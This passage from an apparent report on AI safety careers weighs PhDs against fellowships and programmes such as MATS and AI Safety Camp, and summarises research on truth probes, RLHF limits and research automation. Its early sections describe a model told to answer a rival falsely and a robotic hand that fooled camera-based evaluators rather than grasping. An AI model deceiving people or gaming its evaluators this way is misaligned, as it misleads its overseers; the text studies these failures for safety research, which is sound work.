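Their experiments showed that it often doesn't. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many probes identified the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. An overseer who relied on such a probe could mistake a person's belief for the model's knowledge.

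Farquhar and colleagues concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. There was already a hint of this in Burns's results, where a standard statistical technique that looks for the direction in which the paired activations differ most scored 70.1%, only about one point less than the full method. So most of the gain seems to have come from pairing the statements, and little from the consistency condition.

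*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed a repair to the method that targets distracting features, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworked it again. The most successful follow-up is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, who was by then at Anthropic. Their algorithm searches for a set of logically consistent answers that the model can predict from one another. They then train the model on those answers. On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, this worked as well as training on the correct answers.

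Wen and colleagues' algorithm has the same weakness, though. When they decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, the algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing about the idea of a good poem suggests that rule. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried a range of methods on harder data, including questions where some other feature was more prominent than truth, and found that none was reliable.

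A model's activations may still encode the truth when a probe fails to detect it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a task in which a model should answer an ally truthfully and a rival falsely. Probes fitted only on the truthful cases ranked true and false almost exactly backwards on the deceptive ones, while probes fitted on both kinds of case ranked them perfectly. Fitting probes on both requires examples for which researchers already know the truth, and Burns had hoped to do without these.

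Later work has refuted the paper's main explanation and improved on its method, but the problem is still open. Burns and his co-authors turned a theoretical worry into an experiment that other people could run and criticise, which is a good result for a second-year student, even though the probe would be a poor lie detector.

### The limits of human feedback

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), surveys the main method companies then used to align chatbots. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the first model to score well with the second. Stephen Casper, Usman Anwar and Cynthia Chen, who had won Buterin fellowships about a year earlier, were among the paper's 32 authors, as was Langosco.

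The survey sorted known problems by the stage at which they arise, and classed 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental, meaning that a complete solution would need a different method. One fundamental problem is that simple comparisons don't record how much better one answer is. Suppose evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its benefits in the rest and value it at 0. B is worth 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so training on them favours A.

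Evaluators can also miss what a system is doing. In one experiment the survey describes, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of grasping the object. The survey also cites Langosco's work as evidence that a system can learn the wrong goal even from perfect feedback.

The survey contains no new experiments to confirm or refute, and it acknowledges that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. Wen and colleagues later found some support for the concern that people can't judge difficult answers. Their human labellers could tell whether a man or a woman had written a blog post only 60% of the time, while a model trained without human labels reached 80%. But a chatbot they trained without human labels did only about as well on average as one trained with them.

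The Future of Life Institute lists the survey among its fellows' results. Casper and Xander Davies led the writing. Davies and most of the other authors were not fellows, so the survey might well have appeared without the fellowship.

### How soon the papers followed the awards

The intervals below start in April or May for the AI Fellowship and in the summer for the Buterin fellowship, so they are accurate to within a month or two.

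| Paper | Award | Published | Time from award | Help from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, knowledge test | 2020 | September 2020 | 4–5 months | paid or free access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, safety problems | 2020 | September 2021 | 16–17 months | co-authors at Google and OpenAI |
| Langosco and colleagues | 2022 | May 2021 | 11–12 months before | a DeepMind co-author on the later version |
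| Burns and colleagues | 2021 | December 2022 | 19–20 months | early "resources" from Jared Kaplan of Anthropic |
| Casper and colleagues | 2022 | July 2023 | about 12 months | none acknowledged |

The shortest interval is the least informative about the fellowship, because Hendrycks and his co-authors had probably begun collecting their questions before he won. He was also well into his degree, which he had started about two years before the test appeared.

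Burns is a better example of how quickly a new PhD student can contribute, because he won the award before he began his PhD. His paper came out about 15 months into the degree. But he already had research experience, having helped write the knowledge test while at Columbia, more than half a year before his award.

Calculating the average fellow's alignment output would require a list of every fellow's papers, including those of fellows who wrote nothing on alignment. Many of the first 15 AI Fellows were studying other subjects, so the average would certainly be lower than in these five cases. The five cases still support Hilton's point that a PhD is not a pure delay, and any estimate of its drawbacks should also credit the work students do during it.

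### Whether students needed the largest models

The access students needed to large models depended on what they wanted to measure. For the knowledge test, Hendrycks needed only GPT-3's answers and their probabilities, which OpenAI's interface provided. Burns needed activations, so he used models that researchers could download and run. One of them, T5, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as the largest GPT-3. Langosco studied agents that played simple games, so he did not need a large language model.

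Google DeepMind's researchers were able to test Burns's method on Chinchilla, their company's 70-billion-parameter model. But they found similar problems in the T5 model he had used, so his team could have discovered the main flaw without a company's help.

Access mattered more for testing whether an idea worked in practice. Wen and colleagues trained their chatbot from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and compared it with one trained on the company's own human labels, which a student outside the company could not have done. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that a consistent internal direction for truth appears only in more capable models, but its experiments did not include systems as advanced as GPT-4.

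A different obstacle for Casper's survey was that companies had published too little about how they trained their models. Casper and colleagues asked companies to disclose how they chose human evaluators, how they handled disagreements and what their safety tests had found. They suggested that companies could show sensitive details privately to auditors, which would help with oversight but leave most PhD students without the information.

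## What a PhD teaches that other routes may not

A funder who pays for a PhD is supporting both the papers the student writes and training that is supposed to make them a better researcher for the rest of their career. Students practise choosing questions, have time for ideas that fail, and meet regularly with a much more experienced supervisor. They leave with publications and a qualification that some employers require. But engineers at AI companies and independent researchers also learn to do research, so the case for a PhD depends on how much more it teaches than those routes would in the same years.

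### Gleave's case for the degree

The fullest defence comes from Adam Gleave, the AI Fellow who co-founded FAR.AI. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), he argued that the field was short of research leads and that a PhD was usually the best way to become one. He estimated that this typically takes about five years. He thought nobody could become a research lead just by trying to be an "ideas person", because people learn which ideas work by carrying out a variety of projects.

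Gleave's main argument is that a PhD provides more feedback on research ideas. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone who works alone for five years might find out how about ten ideas turned out. An experienced mentor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising, so a student who brings a new one to each weekly meeting could get some 250 judgements in the same time, with the reasoning behind them. These judgements are predictions, however, and a student who learned only to agree with one supervisor would also pick up that supervisor's mistakes. Gleave recommended learning to predict the views of as many good researchers as possible, including postdocs and older students, until one begins to disagree with them.

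Universities also give students a reason to develop their own ideas. Supervisors gain when their students publish as first authors and get good jobs. Funding lasts three to five years, long enough to try two or more risky research agendas, and students under pressure to publish learn to defend their work to people outside the safety community. Gleave admitted that many students waste this freedom on low-risk, incremental projects.

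He thought the alternatives usually taught less about choosing questions. Independent researchers have plenty of freedom but often no mentor, and he thought most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Lacking a mentor matters less in fields where experiments give quick answers, such as some interpretability research. Engineers at AI companies learn to build things faster than students do, but their managers often set the agenda. Safety non-profits also tend to have fixed agendas, and many of their staff are too junior to be good mentors.

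Gleave did not think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. Like Hilton, he thought contributors could learn more as engineers, and he saw limited use for the degree in communications, operations or project management. Even for future research leads, he thought an engineering job at a top safety non-profit was probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody worked on safety.

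He also identified a serious gap in the training, which teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to help them judge whether success would make AI safer. They have to learn that from other safety researchers, at workshops or during internships. The gap matters a lot to a funder who pays for doctorates to get alignment research, and it is consistent with what happened to the first 15 AI Fellows, many of whom became excellent researchers in other subjects.

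### Objections from Gleave's readers

One reader thought Gleave had missed the most important objection, which was that many PhDs teach bad habits. The reader said that students learn to write to sound clever and to treat ideas as private property, and that they sometimes have reasons to commit fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD without an honest and capable supervisor. A defender of the degree replied that PhD students have other teachers, and that even mediocre programmes drill into them simple practices such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points and reporting confidence intervals. The defender often found these practices missing from safety research by people who had neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

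*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer article about the field's distance from universities, reports a similar complaint. Some language-processing researchers told the magazine that newcomers to interpretability ignored mainstream academic work and so tended to reinvent existing methods. A PhD student has to review earlier work to get a paper accepted, which should make this less likely. But a company or a short course could teach the same habit, and few people would need five years to learn it.

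Other readers thought engineering jobs taught research well enough. One guessed that five years as a research engineer would build research skills about as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better, though possibly not at DeepMind. Another had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little supervision, and had since explored their own research directions with help from a manager and colleagues, but warned that their case was unusual. In an earlier guide, *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave (2020) accepted that moving gradually from engineering into research might be faster than a PhD. He preferred the degree partly because many employers still required it and because engineers would spend more of their time on work other than research.

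A reader with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience doubted that students got much practice at choosing research directions either. They guessed that students spent less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. At 2,000 hours a year, that would be under 100 hours in a five-year degree. They thought their own PhD had probably been worth it, but only for what they learned about the subject.

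Ryan Carey, a research lead, agreed with almost all of Gleave's essay but questioned whether there were enough jobs for research leads. He said large funders mostly invited proposals on a few topics, which left applicants little freedom to lead. Small grants could take more than three months to arrive and then last only a year. Academic jobs meant moving, heavy teaching and less pay than contributors earned elsewhere. Carey said that a big part of him wanted to leave the field for a while. Gleave replied that demand for research leads was huge, but that employers and funders had narrow interests and little time to understand unfamiliar work. The shortage was therefore partly of people whose ideas already appealed to a funder, and a PhD cannot guarantee that a researcher's ideas will.

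One reader objected on mental health grounds, saying they were "fairly committed to not being depressed" and wanted another way to become a research lead. Gleave had called graduate students' mental health notoriously bad, but he thought independent researchers and the staff of some alignment non-profits might do no better. He attributes much of the strain to open-ended research, which a research lead has to do anyway. If he is right, avoiding a PhD would only postpone that part of the strain. But PhD students also have low pay and depend heavily on one supervisor, while salaried researchers can change managers more easily. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* suggests that personal fit matters much more for this decision than for most career choices.

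Readers also disagreed about timelines. Gleave had written that training as a research lead looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better with a ten-year timeline, which leaves about five years to use the training. One reader objected that "within ten years" does not mean "in ten years". Someone who thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within a decade has to allow for it arriving next year.

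### Whether a PhD could triple the quality of research

Another reader answered that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, doing it for half as long could still be better. Someone who spent five of the next ten years on a PhD would produce the equivalent of fifteen years of ordinary research, even if nothing they did as a student counted, compared with ten years' worth for someone who started at once.

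The reader offered the factor of three as an example and called it plausible because research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of researchers or papers accounts for much of the value. This is weak support, because a heavy tail shows that some researchers achieve many times more than others, but not that training causes the difference. The best researchers may have had more talent before they started, or happened to choose a problem that became important.

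The reader did not think people motivated by existential risk should do PhDs that made no direct contribution to alignment, so the factor of three was not an argument for a doctorate in general machine learning.

Two years earlier, a graduate student posting as technicalities asked in *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* (2022) whether the degree improves research taste, which they described as the ability to work out which problem to tackle next and explain why. They knew of no study that answered this, but guessed a 70% chance of improvement if the supervisor had good taste and time to share it, and 20% without knowing anything about the supervisor. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, put both chances at about 95% for new graduates who went to Berkeley, the case he knew best.

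These guesses can be compared with the factor of three. Suppose that a PhD either improves a person's research by some factor m, with probability q, or leaves it unchanged. For research to be three times as good on average,

(1 − q) × 1 + q × m = 3, so m = (2 + q)/q.

| Source of the guess | Chance of any improvement | Improvement needed when the PhD works |
|---|---|---|
| technicalities, any supervisor | 20% | 11 times |
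| technicalities, good and available supervisor | 70% | 3.9 times |
| Shah, at Berkeley | 95% | 3.1 times |

An average tripling is hard to believe on the first line. The other two lines are less demanding, but they still require a typical successful student to become three or four times as good. Shah was estimating only the chance that taste improves at all.

The comparison is also biased towards the degree because it assumes that people learn nothing without one. In the same discussion, the commenter technicalities, who signed their replies as Gavin, suggested the tougher test of whether a PhD improves taste more than at least four years of independent work around a full-time job. Nobody estimated how likely that was. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student and later the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought that most of the skills could be learned elsewhere "with less suffering".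 Doing his own PhD had lowered his opinion of the degree, though he credited it with making him more comfortable working on a problem when nobody could help.

technicalities proposed an experiment in which people who were undecided about an offer from a graduate school would let chance decide. It would take years, and they had doubts about the ethics. Without something like it, a factor of three is an assumption that people can use to explore the trade-off. A strong student with an excellent supervisor might gain that much, but it is too generous as an average for everyone who considers the degree.

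### The case for staying out, and the case for applying anyway

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who started a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and left. Like Gleave, who enjoyed his PhD, the writer relies heavily on personal experience, and they warn that it may not apply in other countries.

The writer's first argument is that most academic papers have no effect on the world. A student may spend a year on a method that no AI company adopts, because the problem did not matter in practice or the right person never read the paper. Company researchers hear about urgent problems as they arise and can use their solutions directly. The writer makes an exception for fundamental research, which may only provide building blocks for later discoveries.

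The argument is strongest for work on the newest models. A lack of computing power had regularly put the writer off experiments they wanted to run. A student can test an idea on a model with seven billion parameters, but someone with more resources has to like the result enough to try the idea on a larger one. The shortage affects research on interpretability or new benchmarks less. Moving to a company doesn't always solve the problem, since some employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

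The writer is also much less impressed by academic supervision than Gleave, because students often work alone and may see their supervisor only once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their topic. Gleave uses the same weekly meeting as an example of rapid feedback. They differ mostly because they compare it with different things. A weekly meeting is a great improvement on working alone, but it may help less than a company team whose members talk every day. Both agree that the quality of the mentor matters most, so an applicant can learn more from a supervisor's current students than from either essay.

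The writer thinks PhDs harm mental health on average and refers to studies without naming any. To show that PhDs were the cause, a survey that found a high rate of depression among students would also need to compare them with similar people in other demanding research jobs. PhD students are also paid badly. According to Transformer, the average stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A PhD also takes three to seven years, depending on the country, which is a long commitment for someone who expects AGI soon.

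Despite the title, the writer accepts several reasons to do a PhD. It gives people room to develop research taste, is necessary for becoming a professor, can add credibility in policy work, and may be the best offer someone has. The writer also argues that doing a PhD could add a safety researcher to the field, even if the training is no better. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will usually hire another person who cares about safety, whereas a PhD student may take a place that would have gone to someone with no interest in it.

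One reply recommended a PhD to anyone who wants to do research and can get a place, because it is the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have one. Students can attend safety courses and fellowships along the way. Used this way, the degree provides a salary and a fairly free choice of work, so its value depends less on what the university teaches.

In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, Bilal Chughtai (2024) urged junior safety researchers without firm plans to apply, because an offer would give them another option a year later. Applications were due in December 2024 for courses that started around September 2025, so anyone who skipped that round could not start before September 2026, even if their plans changed. Chughtai took no strong position on whether people with other good options should do a PhD.

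Applying takes little time or money. Chughtai estimated a few days to a few weeks of work, plus about $80 for each application. Recommendation letters are the hardest part to arrange at short notice, and applicants without research experience may have nobody who can write a strong one. Chughtai had applied the year before while quite unsure, received a few good offers and became more enthusiastic over the year.

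Like Hilton, he pointed out that a student can leave if timelines shorten, though he warned that this may upset the supervisor and harm the wider safety community. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* also treats leaving as a real option and says many more students should quit. Its writer found leaving easier because they had decided, before starting, to reconsider the degree later. They add that quitting is emotionally hard and that some people stay when they should go.

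Chughtai's argument for applying is therefore stronger than his argument for starting. Applying and then declining an offer takes a few weeks at most. A student who followed Gleave's advice and left after two years would have spent them mainly on other people's projects, with little practice at leading their own. The freedom to leave limits the loss if timelines shorten, but a student who leaves early still misses the benefits of the later years.

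### Who has a PhD and what employers want

Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, reported that most research leads had PhDs, even at organisations that did not require one, and thought the degree taught skills that were hard to learn elsewhere. But he could name ten people without PhDs who were doing the work of a research lead and clearly deserved funding. He thought several of them might still do much better work in five years if they got a PhD. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* adds that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

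A high share of PhDs among research leads is weak evidence about the effect of PhD training. If half of a company's 100 technical staff had PhDs, and so did eight of its ten research leads, 16% of the staff with PhDs would be leads, compared with 4% of the rest. The training could have caused that difference, but universities might also have admitted the people who were already best at research. Or the company might have kept the job for people with PhDs, as DeepMind did in 2022 when it required a PhD for research scientists but not for research engineers.

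The split in that example is realistic. According to Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*, about half of the company's technical staff have PhDs and about half had no previous experience of machine learning. Anthropic therefore hires many people without PhDs, but the figures cover all technical staff, from infrastructure engineers to safety researchers, so they don't show how many of those people work on safety or lead research.

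Employers talk more about a lack of skills than a lack of degrees. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Without them, organisations cannot train juniors and so hire only people who need little supervision. Research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to find.

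This supports Gleave's claim that research leads are scarce. It is weaker evidence for the value of the degree as a qualification, because employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a safety researcher they trusted. Ordinary academic references did little to persuade them, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student whose supervisor is unknown in AI safety may therefore need a second mentor who is known there. But some employers found three-month fellowships too short to tell who could work independently. A PhD supervisor has years to find out, so a respected supervisor's opinion should be especially informative.

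Many safety jobs need neither taste of this kind nor a PhD. In the 80,000 Hours newsletter *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Conor told readers that they often didn't need ten years' experience or a rare set of skills. Even senior jobs may mainly need other skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, an analysis of three years of safety job advertisements, found that leadership positions most needed management combined with operations, strategy or policy skills, and that research and technical skills were not very important for them. Research management is hard to staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), and requires people skills and management experience as well as some familiarity with the research. Someone who has spent five years writing papers alone may have little management experience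 or skill with people.

The alternatives to a PhD are also hard to get. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A reader of Chughtai's post said that Britain's government-funded doctoral training centres in AI accept about 10%. The fellowships and the centres may attract very different applicants, and 80,000 Hours associates the path to research lead with a top-ten machine learning PhD, which is harder to get into than these centres. Still, some people who could eventually lead research will have a PhD offer and no comparable alternative.

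### Research training when AI runs the experiments

AI systems now do much of the work that junior researchers used to learn on. David Demitri Africa's March 2026 strategy note, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divided alignment research into four kinds of work. The most routine was technical work with a clear specification, such as running a standard test on a new model, and he expected AI to do nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended technical work, such as designing an algorithm, came next. He thought the other two kinds would take longer to automate: turning a vague worry into a precise question, and deciding which research directions matter. He did not expect AI to replace human judgement in these within 18 months.

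Africa concluded that good research taste would become more valuable, because someone who chooses the right experiment can now get it done cheaply. He recommended that funders stop paying people to implement ideas and instead fund people who are good at choosing them. This is close to Gleave's argument for the PhD, except that engineering jobs compete less with the PhD.

Employers expected much the same. An earlier MATS report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, described several types of researcher, including Iterators, who develop existing research agendas through experiments, and Connectors, who create new ones. In the late 2025 interviews, employers still mainly wanted Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with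 Ryan Kidd of MATS, also reports that demand for Iterators is beginning to change as coding agents make engineering easier. MATS has not formally checked how well its earlier findings held up, and this evidence covers what employers expected rather than whom they hired.

Automation also raises the standard a student has to meet. MIT Economics (2026) warned its PhD students in April that hiring, publication and tenure standards depend on what everyone else can produce. A student who doesn't learn to use AI tools will therefore end up worse off than if the tools had never existed. *PhD Resources*, a 2026 guide for doctoral students in AI, advises against papers that make small changes to models or report small gains on benchmarks, which are no longer enough. Many students used to build their publication records on such papers. If AI can help anyone produce them, they will be weaker evidence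 of ability.

It is less clear how students will acquire taste if they skip the routine work. Gleave advised them to spend the first year or two learning to carry out projects, often other people's. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code because they could not see what was wrong with it. Some routine work may therefore still be necessary as practice, even when its output has little value, and a university can give students time to learn slowly, which a company may not be able to do.

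But AI could also weaken Gleave's main reason for having a supervisor. He valued a mentor's quick judgement because testing an idea took six months. If AI agents cut that to a week, a person working alone could test about 50 ideas a year. They would still need help judging which results mattered for safety, but Gleave thought PhDs taught that poorly. The same tools would also speed up learning within a PhD, so becoming a research lead might take less time on every route. That would make a fixed five-year programme harder to justify.

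As Africa acknowledged, his evidence that human judgement will stay ahead of AI is thin. He knew of no good benchmark for turning vague concerns into precise questions, and his main evidence on strategic judgement was that nobody had claimed AI could do it. He also considered that taste might come from general reasoning and could improve suddenly. In March he tentatively expected AI to handle well-specified mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months after it could handle comparable machine learning experiments. By October, as Todd records, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Deciding which problems matter is a different skill, but this pace gives little reason to assume that AI will take much longer to acquire it.

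Africa's 18-month forecast ends in September 2027. A student who applies to American universities in December 2026 would start their PhD at about that time and graduate around 2032. Even if Africa is right, his forecast doesn't cover any of the years when they would use the training.

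## Training programmes lasting days to months

Someone who applies to the MATS fellowship in December 2026 could finish it before the autumn of 2027, when someone who applied to American PhD programmes that same month would probably start. MATS opens applications for its summer 2027 programme on 17 December and will run it from 1 June to 20 August. Short programmes have existed since 2015, but most of the early ones introduced people to the field or helped an employer find staff, and few led straight to a job in safety research.

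### Summer fellows and workshops for programmers

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program gathered mathematicians and programmers for two or three weeks each summer from 2015 to 2019. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), the 14 people who attended in June 2016 ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent 16 days practising problem solving and taking a crash course in MIRI's research.

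Later classes were larger and harder to get into. MIRI received more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before (MIRI, 2018). Daniel Filan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI was among the researchers who came to discuss alignment with that year's fellows (CHAI, 2018). In the 2019 class, 31 participants spent part of their 14 days attempting alignment research and wrote blog posts about their ideas (CFAR, *August Newsletter*).

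The two-week programme was too short to replace a PhD, and it was open to people before, during and after one. It tested participants' interest and let MIRI assess possible staff. One full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers came from the 2015 class.

In 2018 MIRI and CFAR added shorter workshops for programmers, called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of talks, classes and walks at a former bed-and-breakfast in California. Participants discussed forecasting, where the technical problems might lie and which research might solve them. MIRI and CFAR covered all costs, including flights from anywhere in the world. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, a 2019 announcement, describes the workshops as lasting five days and running about every two months. CFAR spent about a third of its staff time on the workshops (CFAR, 2019).

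The workshops were partly job interviews. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a participant called Arthur says MIRI turned him down half a week after he attended. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the workshop had decided the outcome, because it confirmed that Arthur did not yet know enough about AI safety.

By the end of 2019, CFAR had counted 12 participants who went on to jobs or internships in technical safety research, and it believed the workshops had played a real part in nine of these cases. If 12 to 18 workshops had taken place by then, with about 15 people at each, those nine would be 3 to 5% of attendees. That is a respectable result for a four-day workshop, though it relies on CFAR's assessment of its own programme. The last workshops took place in early 2020, just before the pandemic.

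### AI Safety Camp and its evaluation

AI Safety Camp was for people who already thought alignment mattered and wanted to start doing research. Volunteers held the first camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018. They received 32 applications and accepted 25 people, of whom 21 could come. Participants proposed their own topics, formed five teams, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. They had no teachers, though teams could ask experienced researchers for advice. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting some expenses the organisers paid themselves.

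AI Safety Camp's original proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, aimed for at least three participants to find funding or a research role within a year. The organisers reported reaching this target in less than a month. At least two participants changed their career plans towards AI safety, but many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

The camp could lead to a PhD as easily as to a job. Langosco's work on agents that learn the wrong goal began there, before he won the AI Fellowship. Later camps moved online and grew much larger. AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports 159 participants at the ninth camp, which two people ran.

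Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is the most thorough evaluation of any of the early programmes. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, though their colleague Sam Holton investigated independently. Holton wanted to know how many people had become safety researchers only because of the camp.

A survey of all past participants drew only 24 replies, about 10% of the total according to Arb Research. Four respondents (17%) considered the camp pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If the camp redirected nobody else, the share among everyone who had attended is 1.6%. The four included Gavin Leech, one of Arb's two directors, who was doing a PhD in AI at Bristol. Holton described him as typical of the researchers the camp produced.

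To get around the low response rate, Holton also traced 101 participants from three online camps. Of these, 21 had no publications before the camp and later published on AI or AI safety, not counting their camp projects. Holton then excluded those with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton expected future camps to redirect 5 to 10% of participants. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 15%.

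The camp may not have caused all eight changes. These people had already chosen to spend weeks on alignment when the camp began, so some would probably have entered the field anyway. But Holton's method misses people who became engineers and never published.

Holton assumed 100 participants and a cost of $60,000 to $300,000 per camp, and calculated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Supporting one graduate student cost about $60,000 a year. A camp was also cheap compared with other grants at the time. *August 2019* (2019), a list of grants from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, lists $41,000 for the camp and $36,982 in additional funding for one student's PhD in AI strategy.

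One reader objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be judged together. Another, who had attended a camp, valued it mainly for the encouragement, which they guessed worked 20 times better in person. They also pointed out that the 2018 camp had accepted about 80% of applicants while MATS accepted around 3% in 2023, so the two programmes served different purposes. The camp gave nearly everyone who was serious a chance to try research.

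### Six months at OpenAI, two years at Oxford

OpenAI's 2018 fellowship came closest to replacing a PhD. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) offered six-month paid apprenticeships to people with no formal background in AI. Fellows spent two months working through a curriculum and writing a research proposal, then four months on the project, mentored by an OpenAI researcher. Anyone in the middle of a degree had to apply for an internship instead. OpenAI preferred applicants who could join full time afterwards.

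*OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* (Hall, 2018) reported that all six members of the first class contributed to papers and that OpenAI hired some of them. OpenAI hired all six members of the second class (OpenAI, 2019). Their backgrounds included physics, bioengineering, statistics and classical music, so a company could train some talented outsiders in half a year. But OpenAI took at most six fellows at a time, and the fellows' subjects included robotics and generative models. A funder of alignment research would have the same difficulty with these placements as with the early AI Fellows who joined OpenAI to work on more capable systems.

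The Research Scholars Programme at Oxford was much longer, at two years. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, paid scholars to explore almost any question they thought important. Some studied AI, and one studied atomically precise manufacturing. The programme suited people who wanted to try several kinds of research before choosing a career. It did not award a degree. The institute accepted nine of about 150 applicants for the first class and ten of about 250 for the second.

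No proper evaluation seems to exist. In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the project manager published comments from about 11 of the first 19 scholars and warned that the comments were probably not representative. The scholars enjoyed their freedom, but several found it hard to work without more structure. One had expected to cope because they had written a master's thesis in mathematics almost alone, but then realised how much it had helped that a supervisor chose the theorem and that a proof is either right or wrong. Another thought the programme had done more for their personal growth than for their career or their impact on the world.

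The institute provided six-week project cycles, quarterly reviews, coaching and an advisory board. These may have helped with motivation, but some scholars still wanted senior people who knew their subject. Gleave later saw the same lack of senior expertise as a weakness of independent research.

### How MATS selects and trains its fellows

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22. It gives each fellow a mentor from the start and focuses on producing research in about three months. MATS had supported 446 fellows when it opened applications for summer 2026. It then announced that it was moving from two programmes a year to three, with a ten-week one in autumn 2026.

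Applicants to MATS choose one or more of seven tracks, which include empirical research, theory, policy and biosecurity. They describe their background, answer some questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass the first stage of the empirical track then take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test that lasts three to five hours. After that they apply to particular streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors review the applications, often interview applicants or set them a task, and rank those they want. Applicants also rank the streams, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to make offers.

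About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data. A language model did much of the early sorting. In the empirical track, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%, and roughly the top 600 applicants went through to the mentors.

The same analysis found that applications were a poor guide to who would do well. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained between 8 and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to mentors' ratings. This may be partly because mentors rate only the people who were accepted. If everyone admitted has a high coding score, small differences between them will not matter much, even if coding ability does.

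During the programme, fellows work full time on a project and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A research manager also meets most of them weekly to help them plan and deal with obstacles. Fellows traditionally write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.

MATS streams differ in how much choice they give fellows, according to their published descriptions. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows define their own project within broad themes. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects at the beginning, and fellows try them for about a week before stating their preferences. In a stream on cybersecurity tests, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to carry it out. Fellows in streams like the last two learn how good researchers work, but get limited practice at choosing questions, the skill Gleave most wanted a PhD to teach.

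MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to 12 months, which makes the whole programme nine to 15 months long. MATS has recently granted extensions to about 80% of those who applied for one.

### What MATS alumni do next

As of December 2026, MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. They and their colleagues have produced more than 215 publications in four years. A year earlier, MATS put the share at 80% for those who had finished before 2025. The drop may reflect a difference in what was counted, because the earlier figure was for AI safety and security, which may cover more kinds of job. About 10% of the earlier group had co-founded safety companies or organisations, including Apollo Research.

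In an older, more detailed survey from 2024, MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes about their careers, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

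Independent research is also less secure than a job. One respondent had applied for safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another was working as a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time.

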